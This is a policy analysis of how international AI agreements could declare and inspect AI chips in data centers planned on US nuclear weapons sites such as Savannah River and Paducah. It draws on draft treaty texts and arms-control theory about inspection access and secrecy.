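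Less information is available about Portsmouth. The department announced the project there in March 2026 and later described the Paducah deal as building on the same partnership model. Like the plant at Paducah, the old Portsmouth plant is undergoing cleanup and demolition. But enrichment has resumed in another part of the site, where Centrus Energy runs centrifuges whose design is classified. A data center at Portsmouth could therefore be near sensitive operations even though the old plant is closed.

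The condition of the sites and the commercial tenants suggest that both projects are open halls, but the Paducah announcement gives no rules for entering the campus. A shared entrance with the cleanup contractors, for example, could make either project a gated hall, although the checks at the gate might concern radiation more than secrecy.

### Oak Ridge and Idaho

The department offered two parcels at Oak Ridge and has published more about them than about the other sites. Site A covers about 95 acres west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a large science laboratory. Site B has up to 150 acres at the East Tennessee Technology Park, an industrial park on the grounds of another former enrichment plant. The Oak Ridge Reservation also contains Y-12, which makes uranium parts for warheads, but neither parcel is described as part of Y-12.

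The draft lease for the laboratory land gives the government rights of entry and control over security. It also lets the government end the lease in a national emergency or if the laboratory's mission changes. The government might use its right of entry to bring in inspectors over the tenant's objections, if the final lease allowed that. But it could also hinder an inspection by closing the road for security reasons, and the tenant could do little about it.

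Site B is probably suitable for an open hall, because an industrial park must already admit ordinary businesses and their customers. Site A could be open or gated, depending on whether its road passes through the laboratory's checkpoints. Akers (2025), in *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors*, said the department planned to notify the winner in the first or second quarter of 2026. Reporting on the program at the end of July, ABC News named developers for Savannah River and Paducah but none for Oak Ridge or Idaho.

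Idaho National Laboratory has far more room. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, the department offered about 100,000 acres of the site's 890 square miles and gave priority to about 44,000 acres where companies could build quickly. Some of that land was meant for a small-reactor project that NuScale canceled in 2023. The department expected to announce its choice of developers in December 2025.

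Tenants in Idaho cannot use the laboratory's power lines, water rights or fiber connections. Developers may find this expensive, but it would make inspection easier, because an inspector could check a data center's electricity meters and network links without touching any system that serves the laboratory. The separation may not be complete, however, because the department has historically encouraged tenants there to sign separate service contracts with the contractor that runs the laboratory, according to Hogan Lovells. The department has not yet named a parcel, so a data center in Idaho could be either open or gated.

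### Los Alamos, Sandia and classified computing

Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the NNSA's weapons laboratories, were among the 16 candidate sites in April 2025 but not among the four that the department chose that July. Rorie reported at the time that the department was studying more sites for later solicitations. A commercial data center on outlying laboratory land could still be an open or gated hall, but one that a laboratory built for its own weapons scientists would be a classified hall.

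The weapons laboratories already use classified supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions, and the NNSA wants to add advanced AI. As part of a long-term program called Genesis, it asked companies and universities to submit information by January 2026 on AI for nuclear weapons development and nonproliferation. The request covered classified AI development and possible forms of partnership, but did not commit the agency to a building or a supplier.

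None of the leased projects is known to be a classified hall. The table gives each site's likely class and the missing fact that could most easily change that class.

| Site | Status | Likely class | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | Amentum negotiating a lease for 1 GW | Gated | The tract and its entrance |
| Paducah | Brookfield and NextEra chosen for 1.8 GW | Open | Rules for entering the campus |
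| Portsmouth | Announced in March 2026 | Open | Distance from the centrifuge plant |
| Oak Ridge, Site A | Offered for lease | Open or gated | Whether the road crosses laboratory checkpoints |
| Oak Ridge, Site B | Offered for lease | Open | The tenant and its customers |
| Idaho | Offered for lease | Open or gated | The parcel |
| Los Alamos and Sandia | Candidates in 2025, not in the first four | Depends on the project | The location and the user |

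The data centers planned at Savannah River and Paducah would together draw about 2.8 gigawatts, enough to power nearly 2 million H100s. That is about a tenth of a national cap of 20 million, so it would matter if the United States excluded both sites from inspection. Its case for excluding Paducah, the larger of the two, would probably be much weaker than its case for excluding Savannah River.

### How a customer could close an open hall

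These classes describe the buildings as the department and its tenants have planned them. A new customer could change a building's class even if the fences stayed where they are. To run classified work, an operator would need cleared staff, strict control over who enters and a network cut off from the public internet, which in practice would make the hall something like a limited area.

The department has allowed for this. McDonald and colleagues note that Idaho's applicants may discuss supplying the department with computing, and that the department wants projects that support its missions in science, energy "and/or national security". At Oak Ridge, it encourages projects that help meet the laboratory's need for high-performance computing. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* presents the Oak Ridge lease as a chance to "anchor"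 a partnership with the national laboratories. Most laboratory science is unclassified, so such a contract would not necessarily restrict access to a data center, though a contract with the Genesis program might.

A government could also keep inspectors out of data centers far from any nuclear site. Amazon and Microsoft already run classified cloud services for American agencies in buildings that are not on Energy Department land. If an AI agreement exempted classified computing wherever it took place, a government could close a data hall in suburban Virginia as easily as one at Savannah River, in South Carolina. If the agreement exempted only nuclear sites, inspectors could still enter the Virginia hall but might be barred from an ordinary commercial hall at Savannah River.

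Inspectors might count the chips in a commercial hall one year and find the hall closed to them the next because the tenant had signed a defense contract. Their earlier count would still be useful if the operator had added no chips since, but they could not confirm that. A state that wanted to hide new chips would have a good reason to put them in a hall that had just become secret.

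## What proposed AI agreements would declare and inspect

How much a closed hall matters depends on what an agreement asks inspectors to find out. Governments have not negotiated that yet, but researchers have written catalogs of inspection methods and at least one complete draft treaty. These proposals generally have states declare their chips and let inspectors walk up to the racks, at least until better equipment can replace some visits. They give much less detail on data centers that have other secrets nearby. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement methods, assesses only technical feasibility. It leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty, which may stop inspectors sooner than any technical limit.

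### A one-sentence warning about military sites

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closest to advising against a data center at Savannah River. They wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. Their appendix lists dozens of measures, including "No colocation with sensitive military facilities." They argue that physical inspections and chip tracking may be much harder at data centers that are part of military installations, because sensitive information is more likely to leak. They rate the measure as highly feasible and give it a timeline of one to two years.

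The entry ends there, without defining "sensitive," giving an example or citing earlier work, so it amounts to an informed opinion. Scher and Thiergart give the same "high" rating to inspections of military production plants, while noting that a lack of political will and the loss of privacy would probably be large barriers. They seem to use "high" to mean that states could take the step if they wanted to, not that they will.

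The warning appeared in November 2024, five months before the Energy Department named its 16 candidate sites. Keeping a data center away from weapons work is fairly easy during planning, because the government can choose a tract beside the outer boundary or use different land. Once a tenant has spent billions of dollars on a building, only the roads and fences are easy to change. The NNSA can still make that choice at Savannah River.

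The argument applies much more strongly to Savannah River than to Paducah. A leak about Savannah River's tritium work could do as much harm as a leak at an army base, but Paducah's enrichment plant is closed, so an inspector would find little current military work there.

Scher and Thiergart also advise against putting AI chips in the same data center as other computers that use a lot of power, since inspectors could not tell from the electricity use what the AI chips were doing. But they favor concentrating chips in a few places, because every location needs its own cameras and guards. A 1-gigawatt campus at Savannah River would follow their advice on concentration but not on military sites, while the same campus on private land a few miles away would follow both.

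### Counting chips and checking what they do

The simplest scheme in Scher and Thiergart's report uses no new technology. Each state reports its data centers, counts the AI chips in them and keeps a registry of owners and locations. Inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample of the chips is present. If a state might move chips between visits, inspectors add cameras and watch the exits. Scher and Thiergart think states could begin this at once if they were willing to let inspectors in.

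The proposed agreements would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centers, because fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips. Factory records would also limit what a state could gain from excluding a site. In the earlier example, where the United States left a data center with 500,000 H100-equivalents out of its declaration, China could tell from complete shipping records that those chips were missing, even though its inspectors could not enter the building. The comparison would be less exact because millions of chips were sold before anyone kept such records.

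Inspectors can check a cap on chips by counting them, but checking a limit on how developers use them requires much more. Under one method, the operator logs every job its chips run, and inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs in a data center that both sides trust. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), governments could verify rules on data center AI within a few years if they built such a shared data center and installed special hardware for checking in the others. However, the operator would have to reveal its code to the shared data center, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that in some futures governments might guard that code as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons. In that case, moving a data center from a weapons site to a suburb would not make inspection much easier, because the data center would still hold secrets as sensitive as anything on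 the weapons site.

### A draft treaty with a very low threshold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns many of these ideas into treaty articles with commentary. Like the 2024 report, it comes from MIRI and has the same lead author, so the two are not independent opinions. It is far more ambitious than anything Washington and Beijing have discussed. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and some AI research until scientists know how to build superintelligent systems safely. The two countries would form an Executive Council, and a technical body under it would run the inspections.

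The limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². To stop anyone from doing such runs out of sight, Article V requires every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Scher and colleagues chose the number by working out how long a cluster would take to reach each limit:

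time = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second if it uses a fast, low-precision number format and does useful work half the time. At that rate, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. The roughly 700,000 H100s that a gigawatt can power would pass the lower limit in 14 seconds and the upper limit in 24 minutes. In practice, no developer could split such a small job efficiently among so many chips, but 1 percent of them could reach the upper limit in less than two days.

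Each state would have 120 days to give the technical body a register of its clusters. The register would have to list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist, and the connections between them. States would have to update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and get the technical body's approval for the move. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

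Article V has no national security exclusion, so clusters on nuclear weapons sites and clusters that belong to intelligence agencies go into the register like any others. Inspectors must also be able to reach each cluster, and the draft suggests a journey of no more than 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

The draft doesn't prohibit putting data centers on military land, even though Scher had recommended against doing so a year earlier. It asks states only to keep AI chips separate from unrelated computers, and the commentary concedes that even this is not strictly necessary. Scher and colleagues explain why the draft doesn't keep data centers away from cities, and add that other agreements might treat AI data centers as military facilities. Their reason is the threat the data centers could pose, not a need for secrecy. But if governments did this and applied their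 usual rules for visitors to military bases, every large data center would become as hard to enter as one at Savannah River.

Under Article VII, states would accept continuous monitoring of what the chips are doing at every declared cluster, through resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements or other means. At clusters that matter for national security, the technical body could rely more on instruments and give foreigners less physical access. Scher and colleagues expect military and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring at all. They offer this flexibility as a compromise, though they worry that other states may find it unfair. If the technical body could not get enough assurance about a cluster, the owner would have to switch it off and let inspectors confirm that it stays off.

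The rule on training would bring foreign officials to the site most often. Before any run above 10²² operations, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present at the data center and approve the run in writing. A tenant at Savannah River would need a Chinese inspector on site to train even a modest model. If the tenant only ran existing models for customers, Chinese inspectors might visit less often, depending on which instruments the two governments trusted.

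### Challenge inspections that either side can block

Article X of the draft provides for challenge inspections when a state has credible information about a violation. Scher and colleagues modeled it on the Chemical Weapons Convention but made inspections much easier to block. Blocking an inspection under the convention takes a three-quarters vote, whereas the draft requires every member of the Executive Council to approve one. At first, the council's only members are the United States and China, so the United States could block an inspection if China suspected an undeclared cluster at a US weapons laboratory.

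Once the council has approved a visit, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Both the host and the accuser have to accept the inspectors, and no state has to admit more than 20 such inspections a year. While the inspectors wait, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Such searches are reasonable at a warehouse, where someone might drive off with a truckload of chips. At Savannah River, if "the site" meant the whole 310 square miles, foreign officials could claim a right to search trucks leaving the tritium plant. A boundary drawn around the leased tract would avoid this problem, but the two governments would need to agree on it long before anyone made an accusation.

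The draft also gives the host little protection after a visit. Inspectors on a challenge inspection must pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but another paragraph requires the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, including inspection results, unfiltered. The host could not rely on the technical body to withhold a sensitive photograph, so it would have to prevent anyone from taking one.

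A data center's location could also complicate enforcement. Scher and colleagues want chips in a few known places partly so that other states could disable them, by sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack, if a government broke the agreement. An attack on a data center inside a nuclear weapons complex might look like an attack on the arsenal, so the threat would be either less believable or much more dangerous.

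### Who would inspect, and what would trigger a visit

Past treaties give some idea of who the inspectors would be. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analyzed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Their article came out of an April 2026 research event held by the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control institute at Uppsala University in Sweden. In treaties between two states, the parties used their own officials as inspectors 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors in 47 percent of cases, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties.

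A US-China agreement would therefore probably send Chinese officials to American data centers, as the MIRI draft would. An agreement with wider membership might send international staff instead. The Energy Department would probably find a Swedish or Brazilian inspector easier to accept near a weapons plant than a Chinese one, though it would still worry about who the inspector might talk to. The treaty figures show what states were willing to sign, but not how well the inspections worked, and none of the treaties dealt with computing.

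Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor a new international organization with three layers of checking. A monitoring network would continuously collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and any readings companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit when the data looked odd or a member state asked, and would routinely visit the most important data centers. Unusual computing activity would also automatically trigger a challenge inspection. They want the automatic trigger because states have historically avoided formally accusing a country with a powerful protector. This trigger would remove the veto that the MIRI draft gives to each side.

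Automatic triggers would be harder to set on a nuclear site. The Savannah River project is to have its own power plant, so data from the public grid might reveal little about how heavily its chips were being used. If the network measured the whole site's electricity instead, a change in weapons production could set off an alarm about AI. A separate meter for the data center would solve most of this problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the rules on access to later work, including whether an alarm would allow inspectors to enter a weapons site.

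*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), the newest work on the subject, has both Chinese and Western authors. The paper, which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, examines how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that the other side can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Some of the methods are more mature than others, and the paper calls for further research and testing with governments and industry before anyone settles on an arrangement.

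Narrow claims are especially useful on a nuclear site. At Savannah River, an inspector can check that a leased building contains 700,000 H100s without learning anything about the site's tritium work. To check that the United States is doing no dangerous AI work anywhere on the site, the inspector would have to look into every large building, including those that make warhead parts. Treaty drafters who want access to weapons sites would therefore do well to ask for many narrow claims about individual buildings rather than any claim about a whole site.

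### The register entry for a 1-gigawatt data center

Suppose a company has built a 1-gigawatt commercial data center on a leased tract at a site like Savannah River, and visitors must cross federal land to reach it. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100 chip, the data center can run about 700,000 chips.

If the company had bought newer chips that each did the work of 2.5 H100s and drew 2 kilowatts, it would have 500,000 chips, equivalent to 1.25 million H100s. The register therefore includes the type of chip as well as the number.

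The table fills in the five items that Article V requires, assuming H100s in servers of eight.

| Item | Entry | What it could give away | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates of the building and its entrance | The layout of the surrounding nuclear site | No map beyond the tract's fence |
| Type of chip | Nvidia H100 | Almost nothing | None needed |
| Number | 700,000 chips in 87,500 servers | The size of the tenant's business | A confidential register |
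| Serial numbers | A list of 700,000 | Suppliers and purchase dates | An encrypted list, opened in part during visits |
| Connections | Speed of the links within and between groups of servers | The tenant's network design | Total speeds without a wiring diagram |

None of these items concerns nuclear weapons, as long as the declared location extends only to the fence. Limiting the disclosure of serial numbers would require changing the draft, which requires the state to hand over the full list. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report describes an alternative in which the host submits the complete list in encrypted form, so it can't alter the list later, and then reveals only the entries that inspectors pick.

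Keeping the entry accurate would be tedious. If 1 percent of the chips failed every quarter, the operator would have to replace 7,000 of them between updates, give notice of each delivery, and store the broken ones until an inspector watched them being destroyed.

### From the airport to the rack

A team of six Chinese inspectors now asks to check the entry. The trip is easy, since Atlanta's international airport is about three hours away by road. The team's membership is a bigger problem because American officials will assume that some of the six work for Chinese intelligence. The two governments could agree on a list of inspectors each year and clear everyone on it for this site. The NNSA would also have to waive any citizens-only rule.

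An inspector's camera might conceal a radio receiver, and a radiation detector would pick up information about the nuclear work nearby. Dust on the inspectors' clothes could also carry traces of what a plant handles. Two precautions could reduce these risks without making it harder to count chips. The inspectors could bring two of each instrument and let the host pick one to take apart while they used the other. The host could also lend them overalls and shoe covers and keep these afterwards.

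Inspectors crossing the site could learn where the guard posts are, how many people work each shift and when convoys move. The host would prevent this by driving them in a bus with covered windows, on a fixed route and at a time it chooses. The inspectors don't need to see the road, but they do need to know that the bus has brought them to the declared building and not to a similar one. The host should therefore let them take a single satellite navigation reading at the door and compare it with the register.

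Outside the building, inspectors would want to see how many power lines and cooling pipes go in. A power reading close to a gigawatt would support the declared number of chips. But if the data center shared its power or water supply with the rest of the site, the same meters could reveal how busy the weapons plants were. The host could fit separate meters to the data center's lines and show inspectors only those. A solid fence would block the view of neighboring buildings.

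Inside a declared data center, the main concern is hidden chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says that chips could be hidden in areas that supposedly contain none, or in secret rooms. To find hidden chips, inspectors would compare the building with its design plans and search it while colleagues watch the exits. The plans would expose the tenant's security arrangements, so inspectors should read them on site and leave them there.

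Locked rooms are the hardest problem for inspectors, because a cheating host would put its chips there. Inspectors may not need to enter a room if they can measure what goes into it. If a room's only power cable carries 20 kilowatts, the room can run at most 14 H100s, which is below the draft's threshold of 16. If the cable carried 20 megawatts, inspectors would need to look inside, whatever explanation the host gave.

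At the racks, the inspectors cannot check all 87,500 servers, so they choose some at random. If the register is wrong about a share *p* of the servers, a sample of *n* will include at least one wrong server with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the servers do not match the register, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Three pairs of inspectors, each spending five minutes per server, could check the sample in a little over eight hours. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* similarly rates on-site checks as effective but labor-intensive for confirming where exported chips are. The inspectors should choose some servers from the register to find missing chips, and others by pointing at racks on the floor to find chips that are not on the register.

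The racks also hold the tenant's own secrets. Labels may identify customers, and the network equipment shows how the company links its chips, so the host can cover labels, screens and switches. The chips' memory may contain valuable AI models, so the inspectors should not plug anything in. A technician who works for the host could open each chosen server and hold it up to a camera while the inspectors read the serial numbers, but this would interrupt some customers' work. The server's software could report the numbers without interrupting work. However, the host controls that software, so the inspectors would still want to see some of the chips.

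Before the team leaves, both sides review the notes and photographs together. This is the host's last chance to object to a photograph, because under the draft, all inspection results go to both governments.

The visit would have exposed very little about nuclear weapons, and most of the limits that protected that information would not have hindered the inspectors. The visit would also have been good enough to check a national cap on chips, but much less reliable for checking a limit on training. If 100 servers were wrong, the same sample would catch at least one only 29 percent of the time, and the 800 chips in those servers could exceed 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks.

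The same difference determines how much harm a classified room would do. Suppose the tenant signs a contract with the NNSA and closes off 50 megawatts of the data center, enough for about 36,000 H100s. Those chips would be about 0.2 percent of a 20 million chip cap, and China might accept delivery records in place of a visit. But in about eight hours, the same chips could complete a training run that the MIRI draft bans. The technical body could order them switched off, the United States could veto the order, and China would then have to decide whether the agreement was still worth keeping.

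## Theories of why secrecy prevents arms control

An inspector who confirms that a rival is keeping its promises may also learn things that would help in a war against it. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is the main reason states sign so few arms control agreements. Their argument supplies the reasoning missing from Scher and Thiergart's one-line warning about data centers on military sites. It also helps distinguish secrets that would prevent an agreement from those that would only make visits awkward.

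### The least access that assures and the most that is safe

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money if both limited their arms. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for why they don't, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

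The model has two states, a host that could build weapons in secret and a rival that wants to stop it. In each round, the rival either proposes terms or does something costly, such as attacking or building up its own forces. The host decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the terms and whether to cheat. Inspectors make cheating easier to catch, but they may also find weaknesses that would make an attack on the host more effective.

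A deal has to be transparent enough that cheating doesn't pay. If both states care about the next round almost as much as the present one, this means roughly that

chance that cheating comes to light × value of keeping the deal ≥ chance that cheating works × gain from the new weapons − cost of trying

Suppose a secret program has a 20 percent chance of working in each round, costs 2 units and would bring a gain of 50, while the deal is worth 20 more than no deal. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8, so it must be discovered at least 40 percent of the time to be deterred. In the model, everyone learns about new weapons once they work, which accounts for 20 percentage points. Inspectors can provide the other 20 by catching a quarter of the attempts that haven't worked yet. If the weapons would bring a gain of 100, inspectors would have to catch almost 88 percent of those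 attempts.

The deal also has to be safe for the host. The rival can promise not to exploit what its inspectors learn, but nothing forces it to keep that promise. If the inspectors learn enough, the rival will do better by attacking or arming than by honoring the deal, and a host that expects this will keep them out. An agreement that relies on inspections is therefore possible only if

least access that assures the rival ≤ most access that is safe for the host

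In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach some deal, however tempting cheating was, and inspectors would never have to be certain of catching it. If satellites and spies already provided enough assurance, the states could make a deal without inspections.

Coe and Vaynman ask which other secrets are "colocated" with whatever the agreement limits. They expect inspections to be riskiest at government facilities, especially weapons factories and military bases, and safest at sites that civilian firms own and run in a country with a free press. The planned data center at Savannah River has features of both, since a company would run it on a weapons agency's land.

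### How the argument fits past negotiations

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three arms races that together account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. These were the Cold War, the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, and the dispute over Iraq's weapons programs, in which Saddam Hussein feared that inspections would help his enemies overthrow him.

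Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and conscripts could quickly fill new units. France insisted on inspections, but Britain refused because inspectors would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to help against a German attack. The powers never agreed on limits for air or land forces. A country with fewer working AI chips than its rivals believe might also resist inspection to hide its weakness.

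The Cold War cases show that both the access needed to verify an agreement and the access a state can safely allow can change. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits in the SALT I talks once better satellites let each side monitor the other from above. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles covered by the later Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere," then realized that it could not accept such inspections at its own plants. In the second round of talks, it asked for close access to only one missile factory. It also designed a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their military opposed inspections mostly to hide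 waste and incompetence. Both governments came to consider factory visits safe enough.

This history fits the argument well, but nobody measured either access level before the talks began. Coe and Vaynman infer both largely from what officials wrote and said at the time, and an official who disliked an agreement for other reasons could have cited the risk of spying.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) favor a different explanation, political symmetry. At the April research event in Uppsala, they scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as depth of access and the number of checks. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. START I, a US-Soviet nuclear treaty, scored highest at 58.7, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. The paper attributes START I's score to Washington and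 Moscow having equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

Symmetry doesn't explain the 2015 Iran nuclear deal very well. The deal scored 48.8, although its limits applied only to Iran's nuclear program. The scores cover only agreements that states reached, so they can't show why other talks failed. Symmetry may still matter for AI, since the United States might accept Chinese inspectors at Savannah River if American inspectors could visit an equally sensitive Chinese site.

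The Iran deal also shows how states can leave military sites out of an agreement. Inspectors had wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but did not regularly monitor the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that Iran might have rejected a deal that exposed its bases to American targeting and that incomplete monitoring may still deter cheating. An AI agreement could leave out a weapons site for similar reasons if inspectors tracked chips elsewhere well enough to know roughly how many had gone into the site.

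### Telling military use from civilian use

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later proposed that two properties explain why the conflict between transparency and security is worse for some technologies than for others. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their theory to AI.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how factories make it, where its owners deploy it and how fast they could convert it. If the two uses look alike, a rival needs more access to check compliance. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is riskier because other weapons may depend on it or be kept near it.

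Vaynman and Volpe applied the theory to 24 military technologies. The table shows one example of each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships: limits without intrusive inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons from about 1970: no agreement |

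Nuclear inspectors need close access because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. States tolerate this access partly because a visit to a power reactor reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. Arms control became much harder for satellites during the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and American officials feared that inspections would expose military systems that depended on space. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

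Arms control for rockets became easier when governments separated military from civilian sites. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and spacecraft, so the United States wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, larger space rockets had their own launch sites, and American negotiators had stopped asking for inspections.

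Restricted sites might therefore help an AI agreement if a government used them to keep military computing separate from all other computing. Leasing land at Savannah River for mainly commercial computing instead brings civilian work onto a weapons site.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the technologies that are hardest to control through agreements. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI until someone examines the software, and both armies and companies will use it almost everywhere. They suggest that states agree on rules for behavior, which other states can observe, instead of limits on the technology.

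Coe and Vaynman's forecast depends on what an agreement limits. If it capped the total number of advanced chips in a country, inspectors wouldn't need to distinguish civilian chips from military ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could similarly have made mechanized armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, but this would have done enormous harm to civilians. A chip cap could be far less harmful, though lowering it would increase the harm to civilian users.

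An agreement could also make permitted use look different from prohibited use. Scher and Thiergart calculate that when Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, each group of 128 chips had to exchange about 131 gigabytes a second with the others. Running the finished model for users takes roughly 85 kilobytes a second. Even if newer training methods cut the traffic 10,000-fold, training would still need about 150 times as much. If the agreement allowed only slow links between groups, inspectors could check network equipment instead of secret code. However, a government that abandoned the agreement could quickly install faster links.

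*The Manhattan Trap* argues that an agreement has better prospects if it bans only superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. A project to build superintelligence would probably need enormous data centers that satellites could see, and neither armies nor companies could depend on a system that didn't exist yet. The project would be harder to detect if developers learned to spread training across many small data centers or to use far fewer chips.

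The paper also argues that both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race that might end in war or in losing control of the technology. In its illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that cheats on a restrained rival gets 2, and the rival gets nothing. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* should then do the same if

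10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

This holds whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even weak inspections could provide enough assurance. But the result depends on valuing restraint far above victory. A leader that expected to win the race safely and stay ahead for good would not put restraint so far above victory, and its rival would need much better evidence that the leader was holding back.

### How a move to a restricted site could end an agreement

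In the earlier inspection example, a team at a 1-gigawatt data center needed roughly 8 hours to check 300 servers, which gave it a 95 percent chance of detecting a false register if 1 percent of the servers didn't match the register. Suppose China wants this assurance once a year. If the data center is in a suburb, the United States might safely allow 20 hours a year, so an agreement is possible.

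At a weapons site, officials might have to stop convoys and cover outdoor equipment whenever foreigners were present. This might lower the safe limit to, say, 10 hours. China might also want more access than before. If the data center shared a power supply with weapons plants, China could learn less from the center's electricity use, and it might suspect that the United States had chosen the site to hide chips. If China wanted the same chance of detecting errors in only 0.5 percent of the servers, its inspectors would have to check about 600, which would take roughly 17 hours.

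| Data center | Hours China needs | Hours the US can safely allow | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a suburb | 8 | 20 | Possible |
| At a weapons site, with only the safe limit changed | 8 | 10 | Possible |
| At a weapons site, with only China's demand changed | 17 | 20 | Possible |
| At a weapons site, with both changed | 17 | 10 | Impossible |
| At a weapons site, with its own gate, fence and power supply | 8 | 18 | Possible |

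The safe limits in this example are invented, because nobody has measured them for a real data center. Only the two changes together prevent an agreement here. The last row is based on the assumption that a separate entrance protects most of the site's secrets and that a separate power supply restores the evidence China can gather from outside the site.

### When better analysis also reveals more

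Better technology could make agreements easier by letting inspectors learn more from less access. But Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warned that tools such as small satellites and AI can also extract more military information from the same data. She argued that a new tool's effect on agreements depends partly on whether states can demonstrate control over the information it collects.

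*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this warning to AI compute. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. The agreement would give each side early warning of the other's progress but would not cap it. The monitors could still learn how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which data centers support military work. Each report might look harmless, but a rival could combine many of them with satellite images, hiring records and power data. It could also store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI.

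Daley describes a feedback loop in which a host that fears this kind of analysis provides less data, leaving its rival less sure that the host is complying. Politicians and security officials in the rival country then demand stricter checks, which make the host more afraid of spying. Better analysis can speed up the loop because it makes every piece of data more valuable to a spy.

The minimum access a state needs to be assured that its rival is complying is partly a political choice, and it can rise during negotiations. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could estimate how often they would mistake an earthquake for an explosion, but they could not tell either government how much doubt to accept. The two sides eventually banned tests everywhere except underground, where verifying a ban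 would have required inspections.

Daley proposes *filterability*, which means designing the monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The host must also be able to check what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. The separate power meter suggested earlier for Savannah River would be a simple example, if American officials could confirm that it recorded nothing from the weapons plants. Privacy-preserving devices might do something similar for the computations run on the chips. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but these cover far less than a whole agreement would. No filter could stop a rival's intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

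### Sharing a site and sharing a function

*The Manhattan Trap* recommends keeping the chips that train the most advanced models separate from those that run military AI. This advice is about what the chips are used for, so a government could ignore it without putting any of them near a nuclear weapon.

Under an agreement that limited AI training, a data center in suburban Virginia that rents half its chips to the military could easily be harder to inspect than a commercial data center on leased land at Savannah River. At Savannah River, the most sensitive secrets are outside the data center, so the host could hide most of them without interfering with the chip count. In Virginia, inspectors could reach the building without crossing a restricted site, but the secrets would be on the servers they had come to check. Even an accurate record of how busy the chips were might show when the military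 was preparing an operation.

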